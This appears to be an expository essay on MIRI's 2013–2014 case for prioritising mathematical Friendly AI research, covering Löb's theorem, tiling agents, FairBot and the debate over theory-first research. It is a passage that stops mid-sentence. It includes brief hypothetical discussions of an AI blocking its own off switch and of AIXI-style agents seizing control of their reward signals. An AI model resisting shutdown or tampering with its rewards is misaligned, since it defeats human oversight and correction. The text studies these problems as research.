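# MIRI's 2013–2014 case for putting mathematical Friendly AI research first

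## MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, and it took its present name in January 2013. That spring it cut back its public outreach and gave priority to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI whose goals are humane and stay humane.

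Mathematical Friendly AI research was an odd choice for a small charity. Nobody in 2013 knew how to build a Friendly AI, and much of the mathematics dealt with questions like whether one formal reasoner can trust another. Through 2013 and 2014, MIRI's staff defended the choice to donors, academics and some fairly sympathetic critics. They used several arguments, some of which could be wrong even if others were right.

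### The institute before 2013

From 2000 to 2004 the institute was in practice Yudkowsky alone, working on early ideas about Friendly AI. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, recalled in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that it then grew, and that by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. The most visible part was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began in 2006 and regularly drew more than 800 people. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists past speakers including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Peter Norvig. The institute also ran Less Wrong, a website on reasoning and AI that had grown into a community, and trained people in "rationality", meaning the skill of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions.

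The institute had done little technical research by comparison. It had more than 30 papers of all kinds, but Muehlhauser's tally of its public work on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012 lists only a few non-technical pieces by Yudkowsky, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky had made far more progress in those years than he had published. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it.

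The Singularity Institute first handed its outreach to other organisations. Singularity University, a teaching organisation in California, bought the Summit and announced the deal on 6 December (Singularity University 2012). A new, separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over rationality training. In the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and wrote that twelve years of building a movement had produced enough supporters and potential researchers to move on. Most of the money from the Summit sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

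The sale also forced the institute to change its name, since the buyer wanted no confusion between Singularity Institute and Singularity University. The institute deliberately chose a bland new name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", as MIRI (2013) explained when it announced the name on 30 January.

### The decision

The institute had already turned to research before it began planning for 2013, but it still had to decide which research to do. The staff spent dozens of hours on this between January and March, with advice from more than 20 people outside the organisation, and published the outcome on 13 April 2013 as *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. Under the new strategy, MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research priorities to the mathematics of Friendly AI. The announcement does not include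 the advisers' names or how far they agreed, so the consultation is weak evidence that the choice was right.

On outreach the reasoning was brief. MIRI doubted that more of it would add much, and two university groups were now doing the same job with a prestige MIRI could not match: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. (MIRI has since changed course again. Its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* set out a move towards policy work and public outreach.)

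The new programme was already under way when the announcement appeared. Twelve people were partway through a three-week mathematics workshop, and about 50 guests had attended a "relaunch" party in San Francisco on 11 April, where Qiaochu Yuan, a visiting researcher from UC Berkeley, explained one of the open problems. In its newsletter that month, MIRI described the change as a goal it had held for about a decade.

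MIRI's plan was cheap. It would hold more workshops, most of them with four to eight people and a cost of around $5,000 each. Yudkowsky would write up open problems for mathematicians to work on, and MIRI would host visiting fellows. MIRI had not decided whether to hire researchers, because it first wanted to learn from small experiments how to produce this kind of research. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by arguing that good administrators protect the time of Friendly AI researchers and are easier to find than good researchers.

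### The people

Yudkowsky, a research fellow, had identified most of the problems that MIRI now wanted mathematicians to solve. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015 according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, wrote much of the public case for the new policy. The two agreed on the policy but gave different reasons for it.

Most of the other people who recur in this account became involved through the workshops. Paul Christiano, of UC Berkeley, came to a week-long meeting in November 2012 with the idea that became MIRI's first mathematical result. MIRI (2013) lists three other participants: Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, the last two of whom worked at Google. Herreshoff had a mathematics degree from Stanford and had worked with the institute on and off since 2007. He worked with Yudkowsky on the research behind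 *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which concerns agents that approve successors much like themselves.

Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student at the University of Vienna, became a research associate in December 2012 and developed an approach to the same problem. Patrick LaVictoire led work on "robust cooperation", the question of how to get agents to cooperate rationally with agents like themselves. Nate Soares, who arrived last, caught up on the mathematics from textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses, attended a workshop in 2013, and succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015.

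### Friendly AI, self-modification and the intelligence explosion

"Friendly" is a technical term here. In his 2001 report *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used it for an AI whose actions are benevolent. By 2013 MIRI's short definition was a "stably self-improving AI with humane values", which requires the AI both to start with good goals and to keep them as it changes.

An AI's goals are hard to preserve because a capable enough AI could rewrite its own code or write a new program to take over from it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat these as the same thing. In their model, an action affects the outside world and also determines the agent's next state, so even leaving its code alone counts as choosing a successor. The successor might be very different from the original. For example, a program on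 one machine might turn itself into a system spread over many computers, with no single part recognisable as the old agent. Such an AI cannot assume that its later versions will pursue its goals, and has to work out whether they will, as it would any other fact about the world.

An "intelligence explosion", if it is real, would make the matter urgent. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a machine smarter than itself, which could design a still smarter one, and so on until the result was far beyond human intelligence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated the returns on each round of improvement as an open research question, so MIRI did not claim to know how fast intelligence would increase. But if there are many rounds and they come quickly, people will not be able to inspect each new version, so whatever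 keeps the machine's goals stable has to be there from the start.

In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), MIRI was mainly concerned that no one knew how to make a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences, and less concerned that the wrong people would build AI first. It concluded that it should do research and get others to do it, rather than try to stop bad actors.

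### Three kinds of research, and two kinds of problem

In the April announcement, MIRI divided its past research into three types. *Expository* research collects and explains what specialists already know but have left in private conversations or old mailing lists. *Strategic* research is about how technology will develop and which measures available now would improve the outcome. *Friendly AI* research is about how to design a machine whose goals are good and remain stable.

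MIRI then divided Friendly AI research into "philosophy problems" and "math problems", depending on whether anyone could yet state the problem precisely. Its example of a philosophy problem was extrapolating human values, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. People are too confused about this problem to write down what would count as a solution. A math problem may be just as hard, but a mathematician can read the statement and start work. MIRI hoped that all of its philosophy problems would eventually become math problems.

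For 2013, MIRI put the math problems first. It gave very little to expository work and a minority of its research budget to strategic research, although one staff researcher, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly the whole year on strategic research. MIRI's stated reasons were mainly practical and concerned what a small institute could buy and what would get academics' attention.

In his review of the year, Muehlhauser conceded that people could dispute what counts as Friendly AI research, and for most of the review he used the term as Yudkowsky understood it. Much of the programme therefore depended on Yudkowsky's judgement of which mathematics was relevant.

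### Löb's theorem

One of the math problems turns on a result in logic from the 1950s. Let $T$ be a formal theory, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ when $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers, and $T$ can therefore express claims about its own proofs. Write $\Box_T\varphi$ for the claim, made inside the theory, that $\varphi$ is provable in $T$. Löb's theorem is then:

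$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

This is like a witness who may tell the court "if I swear to this, it is true" only about things she has already sworn to, so her assurance is never needed.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb answered him in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The answer is surprising because $\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi$ looks harmless. It says that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true, which anyone who trusts $T$ believes. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* uses "1 + 2 = 5" as its example. One would like arithmetic to prove "if arithmetic proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proved this, it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

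To prove this, suppose $T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \to \varphi$, and construct a sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $L$ is provable in $T$, then $\varphi$".

1. Suppose, reasoning inside $T$, that $L$ is provable. Then "if $L$ is provable, then $\varphi$" is provable too, because it is equivalent to $L$.
2. If $L$ is provable, it is also provable that $L$ is provable, since $T$ can check its own proofs. Putting this together with step 1, $\varphi$ is provable. So $T \vdash \Box_T L \to \Box_T\varphi$.
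3. By the starting assumption $\Box_T\varphi$ gives $\varphi$, so $T \vdash \Box_T L \to \varphi$. But that is just what $L$ amounts to, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
4. Since $T$ has proved $L$, it can also prove $\Box_T L$, and with step 3 it proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then $\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

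Löb's theorem matters for AI because a self-modifying agent has to trust its successors. Suppose an agent accepts a rewrite of itself only if it can prove in $T$ that the rewrite is safe, and the new version will also act only on proofs in $T$. The old version cannot foresee everything the new one will do, so it would need to show that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. That means proving $\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi$ for many statements $\varphi$ that it has not proved. Löb's theorem rules this out, so the agent cannot approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

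### Should MIRI build the machine itself?

MIRI's two leaders differed on whether MIRI itself should try to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or an equivalent group, as the builder, while Muehlhauser preferred to speak of humanity in general. In a footnote to a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser explained that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should make the attempt, and noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of succeeding first.

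They had to put something in the bylaws, which came up for revision in early 2013. The mission statement they settled on commits MIRI to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and lists four kinds of work: research, raising awareness, advising researchers, leaders and the public, and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Yudkowsky could read the last item as the plan. Muehlhauser could read it as a contingency, and he wrote that he hoped the need would never arise. (The clause did not stay prominent. A later FAQ from MIRI quotes the mission as the general aim alone.)

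Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky still disagreed after compromising on the wording. In October 2013 they met three outside critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a post-doc in biophysics there (MIRI 2014). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser describes his reasons for technical research as "more spread out" than Yudkowsky's, and Karnofsky asks whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing public goods. In either case the mathematics has to be right and the AI's builders have to understand it, but builders outside MIRI would also have to find it relevant and be willing to use it.

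MIRI argued that some questions about AI goals were so confused that they had to be turned into mathematics before anyone could engineer an answer. It also argued that simplified, precisely stated problems were worth working on long before anyone could build the real system, and that AI developers would not do this work unprompted or would start too late. It considered mathematics the kind of research that a small institute could most easily pay for and get academics to read. Muehlhauser also sketched an argument for donors that if nearly all of our influence on the far future passes through machine superintelligence, Friendly AI research may be an unusually good use of charitable money.

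## The argument that confused questions must become mathematics before engineering

In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a short essay MIRI published in November 2013, Muehlhauser argued that confused questions must become mathematics before they can become engineering. He illustrated this with causation. Philosophers had wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what, and some of them thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that non-experimental data can sometimes reveal causes. Programmers then wrote software that finds them in seconds.

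A toy example shows what the mathematics added. Suppose someone records every day for a year whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and whether the lawn was wet. Over the whole year, rain and sprinkler use are unrelated. On wet days alone they are negatively related, because if it did not rain, the sprinkler must have been on. If rain had instead influenced the sprinkler through the lawn, or the sprinkler had influenced rain that way, the two would be related over the whole year but unrelated among equally wet days. So one can infer from the records, without an experiment, that rain and the sprinkler both act on the lawn, as long as nothing unrecorded affects more than one of the three.

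Muehlhauser expected Friendly AI to go the same way. MIRI began with vague wishes: the AI should be benevolent, it should leave room for moral progress, and it should stay beneficent while it rewrites itself. Somebody would have to turn each of these into mathematics before anyone could build it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Some of the questions that a Friendly AI depends on are so unclear that nobody can say what would count as an answer.
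2. Making such a question exact is the hard part. People are good at turning mathematics into machines, and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out".
3. Engineers can build a solution they have reason to trust only after someone has made the question exact.
4. If the exact version leaves something out and engineers build a self-improving AI on it, the mistake could be fatal.

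In the essay, Muehlhauser states explicitly how hard the translation is and how dangerous a bad one would be. He supports the claim that engineering has to wait mostly with the story about causation, and other people at MIRI argued for that claim separately. Peter de Blanc in 2011, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013, had turned toy versions of two self-modification problems into mathematics. Muehlhauser described these MIRI results as a way to gain insight, and did not claim that they fully translated even those small pieces.

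### How an exact question can miss the point

An exchange in Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting illustrates the argument well, though nobody there intended it to. Yudkowsky posed the open problem of describing a self-modifying agent that keeps its own off switch. Steinhardt tried to make this exact by suggesting that the AI be modeled as a computer that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand steps and must halt whenever it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that the halting rule was a property of the machine the mind runs on, and that the mind would build itself a new machine without it.

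Steinhardt then proposed another version, in which the AI pursues its goal as well as it can but must always shut down when a certain light goes on. Yudkowsky replied that if such an AI saw your hand moving towards the switch, it would put something in the way. Steinhardt agreed, which left them with two precisely stated problems, neither of them the one Yudkowsky meant.

Steinhardt guessed that writing up an open problem well enough for outsiders to finish it was 70 to 80 percent of the research. Yudkowsky said this was roughly his model too, although he put the share nearer to half for the Löbian obstacle.

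### Solomonoff induction

Muehlhauser's own warning concerned a much more famous piece of mathematics. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction. A predictor receives a string of bits from its environment, one at a time, and has to guess the next. It considers every computer program that could have produced the bits so far and gives shorter programs more weight. For a string $x$ and a fixed universal computer $U$, the total weight is

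$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict, one compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. If some program really does produce the data, the predictor ends up getting almost every bit right. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually print $x$, and in 2013 engineers had approximated it only for very limited uses.

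Solomonoff induction looks like a complete theory of learning from experience, and Muehlhauser noted that some very sophisticated thinkers had called it one. He said it fell short for "relatively subtle reasons", which he left for Yudkowsky to write up. A year later, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave one such reason in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Solomonoff's predictor is outside its environment and interacts with it only through the incoming bits, whereas a real AI is part of the world it is trying to predict. A perfect Solomonoff predictor cannot appear in any of the worlds it considers, because those worlds are all computable and the predictor is not. An agent that is part of its environment should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody knew how to define that set of worlds or what should count as a simple one.

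The same gap gets worse once the predictor can act. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's scheme to an agent, AIXI, that chooses its actions to maximise a reward it reads from its observations. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent extremely good at this will probably seize control of its own observations, because its reward depends only on them. The formula doesn't specify the state of the world the programmers wanted.

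In the October meeting, Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI with the right goals and stable self-modification, but with a wired-in approximation of Solomonoff induction that left it unable to represent some hypotheses that might be true. Yudkowsky granted that there were "some exotic cases like that", but false beliefs mostly did not worry him. An AI with badly wrong beliefs either corrects them or stops working, he thought, while nothing similarly corrects wrong goals. Muehlhauser's example is therefore the kind of omission Yudkowsky feared least, and AIXI's reward better supports the argument that a subtle omission can be fatal.

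### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky had his own argument for step 3. Amodei had suggested that an AI might explain its plans and take corrections from people, so nobody would need to get its goals exactly right beforehand. Yudkowsky compared this approach to building a theorem-prover without understanding how an ideal one would work "given infinite computing power".

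With unlimited computing power, a theorem-prover could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, check each one against the rules of proof, and stop when it found a proof of the statement in question. This method is far too slow for a real computer, but it defines what a theorem-prover should do, so programmers can judge faster programs by whether they find the same proofs. In 2013, nobody could write a Friendly AI program even assuming unlimited computing power. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI that learns its goals from a species' brains but has no incentive to rewrite those brains.

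Yudkowsky's standard was stricter than Muehlhauser's. Muehlhauser wanted a question that a mathematician could start work on, while Yudkowsky wanted a solution that would work given unlimited computing power. He did not expect anyone to run that solution unchanged. He thought designers might well weaken it and put people in the loop once they basically knew what the ideal looked like, but he objected to starting with the approximation.

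Steinhardt, a critic on most other points, liked questions of this form. He proposed one he had heard from Christiano: how could an AI with arbitrarily large computing resources acquire a utility function (a formal statement of its goals) that it does not yet know? He was much more excited about this than about the Löbian obstacle. Karnofsky thought better AI would eventually give people better tools for such philosophical problems.

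Soares and Fallenstein turned the unlimited-computing argument into a research programme. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced their agenda on 23 December 2014. It talks of systems "aligned with human interests" where MIRI had usually said "Friendly", and in July 2016 MIRI noted that it would get a new title beginning *Agent Foundations*. Its main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a touring "machine" that played chess. Poe reasoned that in a calculation every step follows of necessity, that in chess no move does, and that no mere machine could therefore play. (The Turk was indeed a fraud, with a person hidden inside.) In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that disposes of Poe's argument. Give every position $s$ a value:

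$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the positions reachable in one legal move. With unlimited computing power, a program could work backwards from the ends of all possible games and play perfectly. Real programs can't do this, so they look some moves ahead and estimate $v$ from there, but their programmers know what the programs are estimating.

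The chess example therefore supports this step of the argument. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish knowing what problem a system should solve from knowing why a particular design will solve it. Theorists can't understand a design before it exists, but Soares and Fallenstein thought they could start on the problem in 2014. They also thought testing could not replace this theoretical work, and cited an evolutionary algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. This example is slightly awkward for their argument because people discovered the radio by running the experiment, and no theory had predicted it.

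In the introduction to their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein say they chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that other researchers were neglecting, and that would help with safety more than with capability. They also looked for work that people could not safely hand over to an early AI. They argue that it would have been hard to ask a machine to find good ways to update probabilities before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning, because nobody could have told whether it was answering the right question. This is a fair reply to the hope that better AI will do the philosophy, though it leaves open how much understanding is enough. They thought it prudent to start early because the theory might be needed in a few decades and the field in 2014 was very immature.

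### A success: programs that read each other's code

One philosophical idea did seem to become mathematics. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Douglas Hofstadter thought that really rational players would do better. Each knows that the other faces the same problem and reasons equally well, so they will reach the same answer, and the best answer they can both reach is to cooperate. He called this "superrationality". The idea is appealing, but it needs a precise account of what it means for two players to reason in the same way.

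Game theorists had an exact version of part of the idea, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's solution, in which both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Neither player gains by switching to another program. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that this solution is brittle, because both players have to submit the same program. If one program has an extra blank line, both defect.

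LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, announced a sturdier solution, one of three projects to come out of MIRI's April 2013 workshop. In the paper of the same name, Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) replace the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their simplest program is FairBot. Take a formal theory $T$ like the one in Löb's theorem, and assume that it proves only true statements. Then FairBot, on reading an opponent's code $X$, does this:

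$$FB(X)=\begin{cases}\text{cooperate} & \text{if } T\vdash \text{“}X(FB)=\text{cooperate”}\\ \text{defect} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself. If FairBot ran its opponent's code to see what it did, two FairBots would run each other forever, but looking for a proof avoids this regress. Let $P$ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

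1. FairBot cooperates with its copy if $T$ proves $P$. $T$ can check this by examining the code, so $T \vdash \Box_T P \to P$.
2. By Löb's theorem, $T \vdash P$.
3. So a proof of $P$ exists, FairBot's search finds it, and both copies cooperate.

This also works if two programmers write FairBot in quite different ways. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first". The programs' definitions give $\Box_T B \to A$ and $\Box_T A \to B$. If $T$ proves $A\wedge B$, it proves each separately, and the two implications then give $A$ and $B$. Hence $T \vdash \Box_T(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$, and Löb's theorem gives $A\wedge B$, so both programs cooperate.

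FairBot defects against DefectBot, which defects against everyone, because $T$ proves only true statements and so cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. More generally, FairBot cooperates only when $T$ proves that its opponent will cooperate, and the opponent then does, so no opponent can leave FairBot with 0. A player facing FairBot also cannot get more than 2, so a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Researchers still use this result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the equilibrium in an appendix.

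FairBot needs unlimited computing power, since no computer could finish an unsuccessful search through all possible proofs. Practical versions came afterward, which was the order MIRI hoped for. Bárász and colleagues supplied an implementation in the programming language Haskell, and researchers later proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time.

Muehlhauser was right to say only that superrationality had been turned into mathematics "for the most part". Hofstadter's players cannot read each other's code and know only that they are both rational. They also choose what to do, while FairBot follows a fixed rule, and the theorem does not show why a rational player would adopt that rule. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it a payoff of 3. One reader of LaVictoire's announcement argued that if such programs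 evolved, the population would drift back to universal defection. The reader thought that PrudentBot, a more demanding relative of FairBot, would not prevent this, because it can evolve into FairBot and fails to punish most of the programs that others can exploit.

A year later, Soares and Fallenstein still listed the underlying question as open: when an agent plays against a copy of itself, what would happen if it chose differently? They ask whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts as a copy, and whether an agent that does the same thing only 98 percent of the time does. FairBot can handle the first case but not the second, because $T$ cannot prove something that is only usually true. They also consider Pearl's causal reasoning unsatisfactory here, because standard causal reasoning tells an agent to defect even against its exact copy. Pearl's theory, which was Muehlhauser's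 model of a question successfully turned into mathematics, had therefore left out something MIRI needed.

### Does theory have to come first?

History does not support step 3 as a general rule. The examples below are standard ones, and with others the balance might look different.

| Technology | Theory | Working version | Which led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, 1865 | Marconi's transmitters, 1890s | Theory |
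| Nuclear reactor | Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, 1933 | First reactor, 1942 | Theory |
| Computer chess | Shannon's account, 1950 | Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, 1997 | Theory |
| Steam engine | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Practice |
| Vaccination | Germ theory, later 19th century | Jenner's smallpox vaccine, 1796 | Practice |
| Aeroplane | Prandtl's wing theory, 1918 | The Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Mostly practice |
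| Deep neural networks | Still incomplete | Major results in image recognition, 2012 | Practice |

Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often come before theory. They claimed only that theory must come first where mistakes can put lives at risk. But steam boilers and early aeroplanes put lives at risk too, and their builders were able to learn a good deal from explosions and crashes because each accident left plenty of people alive to study it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the first serious failure of a self-improving AI might leave nobody able to fix it. The steam engine is a poor guide if that premise is true, but otherwise the historical record gives no strong reason to put theory first.

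Readers of *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* did not press this point on Less Wrong, where they mostly tried to identify the men in its cartoon. One commenter noted that the biologist Sewall Wright had already formalised causation correctly for the simple linear case, and belonged with both the mathematicians and the engineers. Wright did this around 1920 while studying heredity, long before Pearl. The remark matters more than the commenter may have intended, because it shows that part of Muehlhauser's own example came from a working scientist who needed the tool for his data. That makes the line from philosophy to mathematics to engineering look less straight.

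Some readers objected to the agenda in another Less Wrong thread, *MIRI's technical research agenda*. One argued that safety and capability "must co-evolve", and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Another cited bridges and aviation, where engineers knew the basic laws but had to experiment because materials and air flow were too complicated to predict from those laws. A defender of the agenda replied that people still needed the relevant physics before they tried to build the Golden Gate Bridge or a 747. The defender accepted that experiments are necessary both before and after the theory, and maintained only that the AI systems of the time were too far from general intelligence for experiments on them to help much. This claim is weaker than "theory first", and it depends on a forecast about which systems would matter.

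A proponent of the agenda later wrote of "resolving these confusions". The word "deconfusion" came later still. Soares used it in his 2018 update on MIRI's research to mean making a subject clear enough that people can think about it without constantly talking nonsense.

The most radical objection in the thread came from a commenter, Mark_Friedenbach, who doubted that intelligence has an ideal form at all. He argued that human intelligence is a changing collection of learned rules of thumb that don't approximate any perfect solution. The person who replied asked what the rules of thumb are for, and insisted that a solution must be easier to find with unlimited computing power than with limited power. That argument is more convincing for chess, where everyone agrees what winning is, than for general intelligence, which may have no single goal to write down. Friedenbach also argued that a human-like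 intelligence's goals will naturally drift, so one with fixed goals is close to a contradiction in terms. If he was right, MIRI may have been looking for a theory that does not exist, and the AI it was worried about would be even harder to make safe.

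## The argument for starting early on simplified problems

MIRI's researchers could not tackle a full theory of self-improving minds directly, so in 2013 they worked on toy problems, which are simplified, exactly stated problems that each isolate one difficulty of a larger problem. The best known was the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky thought a real AI might never run into it, but he wanted people to work on it anyway because it was one of very few parts of Friendly AI that he could give to a mathematician.

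That is an unusual reason to choose a research problem, and whether it is a good reason depends partly on the problem.

### How the obstacle arises

Imagine an agent in charge of a reactor. Its goal $G$ is that the reactor never overheats. It reasons in a formal theory $T$, and it takes an action $b$ only if

$$T \vdash b \to G,$$

that is, only if $T$ proves that taking the action keeps the reactor cool. One of the actions open to it is to build a successor and hand over the controls. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

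1. The agent knows that its successor will do $b$ only after finding a proof of $b \to G$. So if the successor does $b$, then $\Box_T(b \to G)$.
2. Since the agent cannot foresee all of these actions, it needs a general guarantee: for every action $b$, if $T$ proves $b \to G$, then $b \to G$ is true.
3. In symbols, $T$ has to prove $\Box_T(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$ for every $b$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for those actions where it already proves $b \to G$.

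The agent could therefore approve the successor only if it had already shown that everything the successor might do is fine, including draining the coolant. If $T$ proved that every statement provable in $T$ is true, and not just those about reactors, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The usual repair is to give the agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_1$ be a theory $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. Let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. Each generation therefore uses a weaker theory, although the machine should be getting smarter. After a hundred generations, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve any successor.

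MIRI started from the rule that every proposed rewrite must come with a proof of its safety. The rule works well for swapping one sorting routine for a faster one, but it breaks down when the new version will go on to judge further rewrites by the same rule. This obstacle is different from the familiar point that some true statements have no proof. A strict agent will turn down some safe rewrites because it can't prove them safe, but MIRI could accept that.

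Yudkowsky wanted something like proof at this point because errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, an AI that rewrites itself a thousand times has about a 37 percent chance of keeping them intact. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, he calls first-order logic a poor fit for the outside world and says that an AI should reason about the world with probabilities and prove things about its own reasoning. The reactor agent proves facts about the world with certainty, which is the simplification he thought least realistic.

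### Partial escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called agents that approve successors much like themselves "tiling" agents, because the design repeats from one generation to the next like a pattern of tiles. Their draft paper was about 20,000 words long, and the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, warned that the paper was for mathematicians or people who knew a lot of mathematics. The paper describes ways around the obstacle, but they all have drawbacks.

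One is the "infinite waterfall", which came out of work that Yudkowsky did between 2003 and 2009, some of it with Herreshoff, according to MIRI's review of 2013. The idea is to have a descending sequence of theories that never reaches the bottom. This sounds impossible, since any countdown from a whole number ends, but there is a trick. Let $x$ be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Hardly any mathematician believes there is such a number, but ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that there isn't. Write $A_0$ for ordinary arithmetic, and let $A_{k+1}$ be $A_k$ plus the statement that $A_k$ is consistent. One version of the waterfall is then

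$$W_n = A_0 + \text{“if } x \text{ exists, then } A_{x-n} \text{ is consistent”}.$$

Each $W_n$ proves that $W_{n+1}$ is consistent. If $x$ exists, it must be larger than $n+1$, which $W_n$ can prove by checking the numbers up to $n+1$ one by one, so the countdown from $x$ can always continue another step. If $x$ doesn't exist, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't, then set theory is consistent, and so is $W_{n+1}$, because set theory proves everything in it.

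An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs about goals like never letting the reactor overheat, at least in a toy world that runs like a calculation. If the theory proved that the reactor never overheats and the reactor then did, working through the steps of the calculation would prove the failure in the same theory, so the theory would be inconsistent. But consistency is not enough for a goal of the form "this will happen some day". The agent's trust in its successor also now depends on a fact about set theory that is unrelated to the reactor.

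MIRI's researchers found that an endless chain of agents, each trusting everything its successor proves, leads to false beliefs. They called this the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is to press a certain button at least once, and on each day an agent may press it or leave the job to its successor. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will do something only if it has proved that the button will get pressed. Because today's agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed and that it can safely wait. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

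Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", which made progress at the April 2013 workshop, lets the successor keep exactly the same theory. (The name comes from programming, where it means writing a function once so that it works for many types of data.) In simplified form, the theory gets a new symbol $\kappa$ for some whole number that it never specifies, and this rule for every statement $\varphi$:

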